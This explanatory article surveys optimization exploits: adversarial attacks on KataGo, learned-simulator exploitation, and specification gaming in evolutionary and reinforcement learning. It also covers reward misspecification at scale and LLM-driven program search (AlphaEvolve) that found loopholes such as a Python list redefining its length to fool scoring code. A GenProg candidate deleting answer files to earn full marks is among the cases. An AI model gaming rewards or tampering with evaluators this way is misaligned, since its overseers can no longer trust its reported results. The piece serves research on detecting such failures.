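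They trained a new adversary against the protected version, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The adversary lets KataGo build a large group of stones that loops back on itself, then surrounds and captures the group. It won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo playing without search. Its play is otherwise poor, and human amateurs beat it.

More search helped KataGo, but only slowly. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 *visits* (iterations of tree search) per move. The adversary, using 600 visits, still won 97% of games at that setting. It won 82% when KataGo used a million visits and 72% at 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them is uncertain, but the overall decline is clear.

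For most of a typical losing game, KataGo's estimate of its own winning chance was above 99%, and it often collapsed only one move before the capture. Until then, nearly all the positions the search could reach contained the same looping group, and the network overrated all of them. Search could correct the estimate only by following a line of play to the capture, and the network's move probabilities directed little of the search to such lines.

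Wu suggests that the misjudgment comes from a common shortcut for judging whether a group of stones is safe. In Go, a group is generally safe if it surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes. The shortcut treats an eye as false, meaning that the opponent can eventually destroy it, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This works for ordinary groups but can fail for a group in a loop. Such groups are rare in self-play, so the network has few real results to correct the error.

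People can exploit the same weakness. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time without computer help. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that a human professional would almost never lose with. Without retraining, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs.

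### How far defenses have come

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions with looping groups. The existing adversary soon stopped winning when KataGo used even a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the updated network, and the adversary started winning again with a variation on the same attack.

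In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defense and two other defenses. For one of these two, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo against it. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighborhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives the win rates of cyclic adversaries trained against each network. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research organization FAR.AI's summary of the work.

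| Network under attack | Defense | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Hand-written looping positions | 47% at 4,096 visits, 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 56% at 65,536 visits |
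| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Transformer | New network design | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The table can't rank the defenses precisely because each row involves a different adversary. But every defense was still vulnerable to a new adversary, even with far more search than KataGo needs for superhuman play. The result for the transformer suggests that the convolutional design alone doesn't explain the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program only plays opponents that judge positions as it does.

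Some of the newer attacks became less effective when the defender searched more. One adversary beat the network from the nine-round defense in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another induced the December 2023 version of KataGo to give up two stones for nothing, and a rule against repeating a board position then prevented KataGo from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits and did much worse against deeper search. The consequences of that mistake appear within two or three moves, so a modest search reaches them.

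Defending against a fixed attack takes much less compute than finding one. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, if researchers find ways to generate them with less compute.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) alternated convolutional and transformer layers within one network. On 24 games played by the original cyclic adversary, the measured probability of a successful attack was 24%, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network. The mixed network also played better in general. But the test did not include an adversary trained against the mixed network, and earlier defenses also looked strong until an adversary trained against them.

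Wu says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, thanks to more hand-made examples. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Looping groups can differ in size, eyes, remaining empty adjacent points and the groups fighting around them, in too many combinations to cover by example.

### Planning in a learned simulator

A Go program searches using the exact rules of the game, so every position in its search tree could occur, even if its score is wrong. Robots and web agents often have no such rules, but their developers can train a *world model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A planner that uses a world model can mispredict future states as well as misjudge how good they are.

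In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a player for a scenario in the video game Doom where monsters throw fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. One network compressed each image and another predicted the next compressed image. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a small controller entirely inside these predictions. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later version of the work, reports that the controller learned to move in ways that extinguished fireballs as they formed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that this is impossible in the real game.

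The remedy was to make the simulator more random. The simulator produced a probability distribution over possible next states, and a temperature setting controlled how widely it sampled from that distribution. The researchers trained a controller at each temperature and tested it in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
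| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, so the controller got a nearly perfect score in simulation but did worse in the real game than random play, which averaged 210. Raising the temperature to 1.15 cut the simulated score by more than half but increased the real score more than fivefold, past the previous best of 820. An exploit depends on the simulator responding in a particular way, and random sampling makes that response unreliable. At 1.30, the simulated game was too difficult to learn from. The researchers would have chosen 0.10 from the simulated scores alone, so they needed the real game to find the right temperature.

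Simulations become riskier with every step, as beam search does, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a bound under which the gap between simulated and real returns grows in proportion to both the length of the simulation and the error per step. Planning adds a selection effect because a planner selects the simulated futures with the highest scores, including those that score well only because of an error. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have called this "hallucinating value."

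*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines when such exploitation is avoidable. It defines a simulator as exploitable if some policy, or way of acting, is better than another in reality but worse in the simulator. If policies may change over time without restriction, every simulator that is at all informative is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does. The paper extends this result to any set of fixed policies that includes all small variations on some policy. Choosing from a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either. Mild conditions ensure that some imperfect reward function is informative yet never reverses a true preference between policies on the list, but the same conditions don't ensure that such a simulator exists.

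Under this strict definition, a simulator counts as exploitable even if it misorders only two terrible policies that no planner would choose, so the theorem doesn't imply that planning will usually go badly. The paper also studies a weaker requirement, which allows for a margin of error, and derives a "safe horizon" within which a planner can meet it. If the simulator mispredicts each policy's return by at most D, it can't misorder two policies whose predicted returns differ by more than 2D. A shorter horizon helps because errors have less time to build up, which keeps D small.

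### Ensembles, short simulations and pessimism

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a simulator and uses it to plan or train. Researchers have developed several ways to limit exploitation of the simulator's errors, and *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) describes two from 2018 and 2019.

The first, PETS, trains an ensemble of simulators and uses them to simulate many futures for each plan. The simulators' predictions tend to be similar where training data are plentiful and to differ elsewhere. Suppose an exploit earns 100 in one of five simulators and nothing in the other four, while an ordinary plan earns 30 in all of them. The exploit averages 20, so the planner chooses the ordinary plan. As with ensembles of reward models, averaging does not remove errors that all the simulators share.

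The second, from Janner and colleagues, keeps simulations short. The agent starts each one from a state it has actually visited and simulates only a few steps, so errors have little time to build up. But a short simulation can't show what happens later, so a learned value function has to estimate the rest. If that function overrates a family of states, the agent faces the same problem as KataGo.

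Pessimistic methods subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the simulator seems unreliable. If $\hat r(s,a)$ is the predicted reward for action a in state s, the planner uses

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where u measures uncertainty, such as the disagreement within an ensemble, and λ sets how cautious the planner is. A plan with a predicted return of 14 and a total uncertainty of 9 is worth 5 when λ = 1, less than a plan with a predicted return of 10 and an uncertainty of 2. If the penalty always covers the simulator's error, the adjusted return never exceeds the real one, so the planner can't gain from an exploit. In practice, u is itself a learned estimate and can be too low exactly where the simulator is confidently wrong.

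Pessimism is most useful when an agent must learn from a fixed set of recorded data, because the agent can't test its predictions. An agent that can collect new experience may do better to visit some uncertain states, since the real outcomes would correct the simulator. Avoiding those states leaves the errors in place and rules out any good strategies that pass through them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* concludes that the available remedies help with accumulating errors but none eliminates them.

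### Language-model agents that simulate before acting

Researchers also use language models as simulators for agents that browse websites or call software tools. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a common pattern in which the agent proposes several actions, a world model predicts the immediate consequence of each, and the system picks the action whose predicted outcome scores best. Most of these methods look only one or a few steps ahead.

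The survey reports that WMA, a web agent that scores short descriptions of how a page would change, performs competitively with agents that use tree search, at a much lower cost. SimuRA consistently completed more web-browsing tasks than an agent that chose its actions without simulation. These gains come from shallow lookahead, so they don't show at what depth prediction errors would outweigh the benefits. Acting after only a few simulated steps also helps, because the agent then sees the real page and can plan again from there.

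Other agents simulate a longer plan before they act. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), the agent generates a series of tool calls, receives a simulated response to each, and revises the plan until it looks workable. One of the paper's examples begins with a call that lists the available networks. If the simulated list included a network that didn't exist, later calls in the plan could refer to it, and the plan would still look consistent. The simulator in *Seer* (2026) predicts only the response to an individual tool call instead of modeling the whole environment, and a separate evaluator helps a research agent choose among the options.

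*Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) proposes measuring such errors with a *hallucinated-state rate*. It represents the environment as a set of connected items, and the rate is the share of items whose predicted status is wrong. Even a low rate can spoil a plan. With 20 items and a rate of 5%, each predicted state contains one wrong item on average, and the plan may depend on that item. As a remedy, the paper proposes guiding the agent with a second, smaller model that learns directly from observed changes in the environment.

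Games allow a stricter check. In *Mind-Studio* (2026), the world model is a program that computes how objects in an Atari game move. The researchers run it several steps ahead along different branches, draw the resulting screen and compare it pixel by pixel with what the real game produces after the same actions. This catches errors in the states that lookahead reaches, including errors that appear only after several steps. But the check requires an environment that researchers can reset and replay as often as they like, such as a game emulator, so it usually isn't possible on a live website.

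## Strategies designers did not foresee in evolution and games

The Doom controller described above exploited a flaw in a learned simulator. Handwritten simulators and scoring rules have flaws too, and evolutionary search and reinforcement learning have exposed many of them. These methods have also found excellent solutions that nobody had thought of, and such a solution can look the same as an exploit if only the score is checked.

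Lehman and colleagues report two cases that show how hard it can be to tell a real solution from an error. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected to wait many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These solutions exploited a bug in the simulator. Forces too large for it to store rolled over to zero, so an enormous braking force could count as no force at all. In the second case, Babak Hodjat's system evolved rules for a multiplexer, a device that passes on one chosen input out of several. The solution had fewer rules than the experimenters thought possible, so they suspected a scoring bug, but the rules gave the right output for every possible input. The solution could use fewer rules because it relied on the fixed order in which the logic engine evaluated them.

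### Why search finds what people overlook

Random variation starts from whatever is common among the designs that the program can represent, which may be quite different from the proven designs an engineer usually starts from. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots that drive toward a light. The textbook robot steers with small corrections to the left and right, but many of the evolved robots reached the light by spinning. Lehman and colleagues explain that a very large share of the possible settings produce spinning, while few produce the delicate balance that the textbook design needs. Spinning also kept working at high motor speeds, where the textbook design failed, and the spinning robots got stuck in corners less often.

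Requirements missing from the score also have no effect on the search, even when they are obvious to an expert. A team of physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and used their well-tested energy model as the fitness function. The program put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists patched the model to forbid this, the program returned arrangements that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. In lens design, an evolved system beat the best earlier solutions by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was over 20 meters thick.

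Partial successes let a search reach designs that are too rare to find with a single random guess. Suppose a design works only if 20 switches are all set correctly. A random guess succeeds about once in a million tries. But if each correct switch raises the score, a program can start with half of them right, flip one at random on each try, keep only the improvements, and finish in about 60 tries. Real problems rarely reward every correct step this way. In an experiment by Richard Lenski and colleagues, digital organisms in about half of the populations evolved the ability to tell whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. Some of the successful lineages first went through harmful mutations, two of which cut fitness by half. A population can keep a worse variant long enough for a later change to make it useful.

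### Falling creatures and missing files

In *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) evolved simulated animals made of blocks. According to Lehman and colleagues, a land creature's score was its average speed during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Some added a somersault to travel farther. The creatures did move at the measured speed, so they were exploiting a loophole in the objective. Sims closed it by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

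Some of his swimming creatures exploited errors in the simulator, which calculated motion in small steps and became less accurate when parts moved fast. They twitched small body parts to gain energy from these errors and swam at impossible speeds. A better scoring rule for speed would not have helped, because the fault was in the simulator.

Closing one loophole can open another. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and first scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Some grew into tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and some creatures improved on earlier jumps nearly tenfold. When he watched them, he saw a creature with a heavy head on a long pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled headfirst, which swung the foot high into the air.

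GenProg repairs faulty computer programs by evolution, scoring each candidate by how many tests it passes. In one evaluation, the tests checked whether the output of a sorting program was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly received perfect scores, but the researchers inspected them by hand and found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the scoring code then gave every candidate full marks.

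The empty list is a loophole, since the tests measured exactly what their writers had specified. Deleting the files caused an evaluator error, because the comparison behind the score never took place. That one program's access to the scoring files made every candidate's score meaningless, whereas in best-of-n sampling one overrated answer doesn't change the scores of the rest.

### Circuits that used their surroundings

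When candidates are tested on real hardware instead of in a simulator, search can use physical effects that a designer would ignore. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved a circuit on a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by software. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using a 10 × 10 block of cells and no clock. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the signals it had to time, and many people thought the task was impossible.

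Each candidate received five half-second bursts of each tone, in random order. Its score was

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

where $i_t$ is the output voltage added up over burst t, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the sets of 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts. A circuit scores well if its output is high for one tone and low for the other. With both constants set to 1, the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones, so a circuit that merely copied its input earned some credit, and the search got stuck there. Thompson adjusted the constants until copying scored zero. Earlier attempts had failed for a different reason. They checked only whether the output counted as high or low, and so gave no credit for small improvements.

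The run took two to three weeks, with 50 circuits in each of 5,000 generations. At generation 220, the best circuit mostly copied its input. By generation 3,500 its output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and a few of those had no wired path to the output. They probably acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling with their neighbors.

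Whether this is a valid discovery depends on what the circuit is for. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only at the temperature of the lab, but Thompson found that it worked perfectly across the 10 °C range in which it had evolved and began to make brief errors outside that range. Moving it to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%. A different circuit from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit met Thompson's goal, which was to work on that chip in that room. A manufacturer who needed a million interchangeable chips would call it a loophole, because the score left out every other chip. To address this, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages.

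In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe a circuit that failed more clearly. Layzell wanted oscillators that produced a steady 25 kHz signal from ten transistors without capacitors. Transistor networks hardly ever oscillate by chance, and early runs that rewarded only oscillation made no progress, so he rewarded any strong output, even noise, and added a further reward for a steady frequency near the target. Ten of 20 runs then produced real oscillators within 1% of 25 kHz.

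Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed weak signals whose frequency jumped around. These circuits were picking up and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The program sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were stable enough over that time to pass for oscillation, so the high scores were an evaluator error. The reward for noise made this error more likely, although the search needed that reward to get started. A longer sample would have exposed these circuits, but it would not have revealed that some of the real oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

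The radio was useless as an oscillator, but it was a discovery for Bird and Layzell, who were interested in how new sensors evolve. Nobody had given the circuit an antenna or put any information about radio waves into the program.

### A bug in Q*bert

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used a simple evolution strategy to train neural networks to play eight Atari games. In each round, the program made 798 random variations of the current network, played a game with each and used a weighted average of the 50 that scored the most points as the next network.

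In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. One network learned to jump off the edge when an enemy was beside it, so that the enemy followed and died. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the player lost a life, but the points for the kill were enough to earn it back, and the cycle could repeat indefinitely. Lehman and colleagues instead say that the game didn't count the jump as a lost life, which would make the trick a bug rather than a loophole in the game's rules.

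Another solution finished the first level of Q*bert and then hopped around in a way that looked random. The game didn't move on to the next level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million, when the previous best was about 24,000. Developers of the original Q*bert, who had worked on a different version, hadn't known about this bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found it by watching the network play, and they still don't know what triggers it.

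This network averaged 263,242 points over 30 test games, but the average is a poor guide to its behavior. Eight games with close to a million points each account for almost all of it, and the other 22 ended with low scores.

### Hide-and-seek

In Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues' *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), two teams of simulated agents used reinforcement learning to learn hide-and-seek. At each time step, the hiders got +1 if the seekers could see none of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. The agents could move and lock boxes and ramps, but the reward did not depend directly on these objects. Each new tactic one team learned changed the problem the other team had to solve.

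| Games played | New behavior |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb in |
| About 110 million | Hiders first move the ramps far away and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
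| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

The researchers had expected the ramp defense to be the last stage. Quanta Magazine reports that they had predicted chasing, hiding and shelters, but not that agents would ride boxes, which the researchers named "box surfing." Box surfing works because an agent can push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, and a box it is gripping moves with it.

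Baker and colleagues count box surfing among the six strategies that show what competition can produce, but later list it with the "small inaccuracies" in the environment that agents exploited. It is a valid tactic in the game as programmed, but it exploits a simulator error if the game is meant to represent physical bodies. Packt Hub, repeating a list from OpenAI, mentions less ambiguous exploits, such as hiders using the contact physics to push ramps out of the play area and seekers launching themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

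In one variant of the game, the seekers had to collect food and the hiders had to protect it. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation period, when the seekers couldn't move, to push them into a corner and wall them in with boxes. This protected the food more efficiently than a fort would have, and it didn't depend on any flaw in the game's physics.

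The reward was little help in spotting these changes. When one side gains, the other loses, and the hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams lacked time to lock them all. The researchers followed the stages by watching games and counting how often agents moved and locked each kind of object.

### Discoveries in Go and chess

Board games provide the clearest examples of unexpected but valid strategies, because the rules decide who has won. On move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a move professionals would rarely consider that early. One of AlphaGo's networks, trained on human games, estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. The search selected it anyway because the positions that followed scored well.

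AlphaGo won that game, but one win can't prove that a particular move was the best. The fourth game showed that the same evaluator could be badly wrong. AlphaGo answered Lee's unexpected move 78 with a mistake, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, reported that the program still estimated its winning chances at about 70% on move 79. The estimate didn't collapse until around move 87, and Lee won. At move 79, no one could have detected the error from the estimate alone.

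The evidence for AlphaZero's chess is stronger because it comes from many games. In a 1,000-game match published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 against Stockfish, then the leading conventional program. It often gave up pawns or pieces for freedom of movement that helped only much later, and it often advanced the pawn at the edge of the board toward the opposing king. Human experts knew these ideas but had trusted them less. The match is evidence that the style works as a whole, since Stockfish used its own evaluator and the rules determined the results. It doesn't show that every sacrifice was sound, just as KataGo's long record of wins didn't show that it misjudged looping groups.

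People can learn some of this knowledge. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and chose positions to illustrate them. Four top grandmasters got better at solving such positions after studying the concepts. Four players are too few to show how widely this would work, and learning AlphaZero's choices does not show that they are correct. But if the concepts were only accidental exploits of AlphaZero's evaluator, strong players probably could not have learned them and applied them to new positions.

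Chess endgame databases give exact results without such inference. A program lists every position with a given set of pieces, then works backward from the checkmates, marking a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Since 1851, experts had believed that a lone knight could hold out against two bishops in a certain defensive position. In 1983, the computer scientist Ken Thompson (not the Thompson of the tone circuit) built a database showing that the bishops can break this defense and generally win, although it can take up to 66 moves.

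The stated objective matters even for a database of chess endings. In tournament chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. If a database ignores this rule, the wins it lists are correct under its own objective, but a player may be unable to achieve them in a tournament because the opponent can claim a draw first. The chess federation temporarily extended the limit for some endings, then returned to 50 moves for all of them.

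### Sorting the cases

The introduction gave two checks for a surprising result: measuring the stated objective again independently, then asking whether the outcome is what people wanted. In these cases, the simulator counts as part of the measurement.

| Case | Does the score hold up? | Does the result serve the aim? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft braking | No | No | Simulator error |
| Small multiplexer | Yes, on every input | Yes | Valid discovery |
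| Falling creatures | Yes | No | Loophole |
| Twitching swimmers | No | No | Simulator error |
| Empty list | Yes | No | Loophole |
| Deleted answer files | No | No | Evaluator error |
| Tone circuit | Yes, on that chip | For research, but not for mass production | Valid discovery or loophole |
| Radio | No | Not as an oscillator | Evaluator error |
| Q*bert, baiting the enemy | Yes, if the life is really lost | Only if points are the aim | Loophole |
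| Q*bert, blinking platforms | No | No | Simulator error |
| Box surfing | Only in that simulator | Only within the game | Simulator error or valid discovery |
| Trapped seekers | Yes | Yes | Valid discovery |
| Move 37 | Probably | Yes | Valid discovery |
| AlphaZero's style | Yes, over many games | Yes | Valid discovery |
| Two bishops against a knight | Yes, exactly | Yes, apart from the 50-move rule | Valid discovery |

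Nearly every case in the table had a high original score. The differences between the cases showed up in other information, such as an oscilloscope trace, a video, a full test or a match against another program.

Candidates must not be able to exploit the differences between the second measurement and the first. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed those that copied themselves faster than their parents. Replication rates stayed flat at first, then rose again. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when those inputs appeared. Ofria randomized the inputs, but some organisms then performed the tasks that sped up their replication only part of the time, and passed the test by chance. He solved the problem by comparing organisms with their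 ancestors in the main environment, where a mutant couldn't slow its replication to avoid removal without losing its advantage.

### What the anecdotes can establish

Lehman and colleagues gathered their stories through mailing lists and picked 32 of 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. They asked the original researchers for first-hand accounts, so the collection is good evidence that such surprises happen. It is almost no help in estimating how often they happen, because we don't know how many runs produced the 90 submissions. The selection favors the most entertaining cases, but many other surprises never reach print because researchers tend to fix a bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version.

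A few original papers do report ordinary runs. Half of Layzell's 20 runs produced true oscillators. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, report that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs, at a cost of $8 each. But a bug counted as fixed when the program passed its tests, which is the proxy that GenProg maximizes, so these fixes could be spurious too, like the deleted files and empty lists. Formal checks of GenProg and three other repair tools later found them more likely to accept a spurious fix than to produce a real one. The famous exploits may therefore be the most visible cases of a common problem, in which many failures look like reasonable patches. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, still value GenProg, mainly for showing that a program could automatically generate useful patches for non-trivial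 bugs.

Most of these sources also don't vary the amount of search, so they can't show whether stronger search makes exploits more common, though two offer partial evidence. In the Q*bert experiment, the three training runs scored between 5,850 and 8,000 after the equivalent of one hour. After five hours, they scored 5,137, 16,673 and 263,242, so the bug appeared only with longer training, and in only one of the three runs. Across all eight games, longer training significantly improved 16 of 24 results, and most of those gains had nothing to do with bugs.

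In Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek experiments, agents trained on batches of 32,000 or more learned the ramp defense, while those trained on 8,000 or 16,000 never did. All six stages appeared when rooms, boxes and starting positions were random, but only two appeared when boxes and starting positions were fixed and there were no walls. More computation and more varied conditions produced more unforeseen strategies, but hide-and-seek has no separate measure of true value, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the strategies became more harmful.

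### Testing more capable agents on the same flawed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed rewards, each paired with a true reward, for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the flawed rewards and varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Network size affects what an agent can learn rather than how many candidates it considers when used, but increasing it similarly widens the range of strategies that optimization can reach.

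For five of the nine rewards, larger networks led to a lower true reward, and in four of those it fell suddenly. In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway from a ramp. The true aim was a short average commute, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Networks above a certain size kept the car stopped on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway moved faster, but anyone stuck on the ramp had a very long commute.

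Testing only the smaller networks would have shown no sign of this. The flawed reward and the true one can also agree closely over ordinary behavior. In most of the tasks where Pan and colleagues compared them, the two were positively correlated, even for agents that scored poorly on the true reward. However, the declines were worst where the correlation was weakest, and pairs with very high correlation showed no decline.

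The four rewards that caused no harm also matter, because the anecdotes rarely include such cases. One version of Riverraid rewarded agents for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, so they survived longer and scored more by passing checkpoints. Some agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while time kept running, which earned them a high reward for surviving without shooting.

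Whether a proxy reward proves harmful can depend on how agents are made more capable. Another Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, caused no decline in the true reward as networks grew. But when agents trained for longer, the true reward rose and then fell under what appears to be the same proxy. In a traffic task, finer control of the cars lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More testing of the population had a similar but smaller effect in the pandemic task. Because the proxy reward did not rise in these last two experiments, over-optimization in the strict sense may not fully explain the declines.

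Two of the five declines also depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the true reward includes the political damage from imposing restrictions before people can see the danger. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, so they did worse on the true reward, which is based on the patient's expected costs. A health official or a well-insured patient might consider either strategy a valid discovery. The traffic results don't have this ambiguity, because a car that never gets off the ramp is clearly a failure.

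Pan and colleagues chose the flawed rewards themselves, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real rewards fail. Unlike the anecdotes, their experiment keeps the flaw fixed while changing the agent. They also tested whether software could flag the bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted, moderately capable agent. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing gives 50%. The best detector for the pandemic task scored 88%, but another scored 45% on the same task, and each of the three fell below 60% in at least one test. An operator who doesn't know what kind of exploit to expect would have trouble choosing among them.

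## Program search by language models: discoveries and exploited scoring code

GenProg and the other evolutionary systems above changed their candidates at random. In newer systems, a language model writes the changes. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve is an open-source program with the same design.

### The AlphaEvolve loop

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, list what an AlphaEvolve user supplies: a plain-language statement of the problem, a simple starting program, and scoring code that returns one or more numbers for any candidate. AlphaEvolve can't edit the scoring code. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, set out the steps that OpenEvolve then repeats:

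1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier programs, favoring recent ones with high scores, and adds a few other programs as examples.
2. A language model reads them and writes an edit to the parent.
3. The scoring code runs the edited program, first on a small, cheap test and then on a larger one.
4. The new program enters the archive if it beats the program it would replace, and it can then become a parent.

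The archive is a grid that groups programs by features such as length. Each cell keeps only its best program, which preserves some variety. Several archives, called islands, run side by side and occasionally exchange programs. In one of Poudel and colleagues' long runs, about 12% of the edits reached the archive.

The language model's parameters stay fixed, but its prompt changes as better programs appear, so later candidates build on the best earlier ones. An AlphaEvolve run can last for days and produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long, so nobody can read more than a few of them.

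### What the model's knowledge adds

A random change to a working program usually breaks it, while a language model can base its change on an analysis of the problem. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), for example, lets the model run its own experiments before it submits a program. The task was to pack items of 20 to 100 units, arriving one at a time, into bins that hold 150. The usual rule, Best Fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that has room.

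The model simulated 400 sequences of items and found that 58% of the wasted space was in bins with less than 20 units left, too little for any item. It estimated how much of any remaining space would eventually be wasted, and wrote a rule that places each item where it reduces expected waste most. This first submission cut the number of bins used from 6.6% to 5.4% above a theoretical minimum. When Peng and colleagues disabled only the experiments, final results were about 2 percentage points worse with each of three language models.

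Some of the knowledge comes from the prompt. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran the ShinkaEvolve system on a standard problem, fitting 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. The default prompt includes the best known result and several expert hints, such as placing circles at the corners. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in one of three with a bare description of the problem.

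Knowledge of programming also helps a search find loopholes. *AI Finds A Way* argues that the abilities of modern models can "supercharge" older failures of this kind. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One mathematician reported that the system had created a new type of list "in which it updated the meaning of length."

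Python's length function runs a method that the object itself can define, so a program can return something that behaves like a list of 10 points but reports a length of 1,000. Scoring code that rewards length would give this object a high score, even if the scoring code is protected from edits. A random mutation would be very unlikely to produce such an object, but any model trained on Python code has been trained on examples of how to write one.

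### New mathematical constructions

Program search suits problems whose answer is an object that a computer can check. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaEvolve as designed mainly to construct complicated objects with good numerical properties. AlphaEvolve often evolves a program that searches for the object, rather than the object itself, with different heuristics for different phases of the search.

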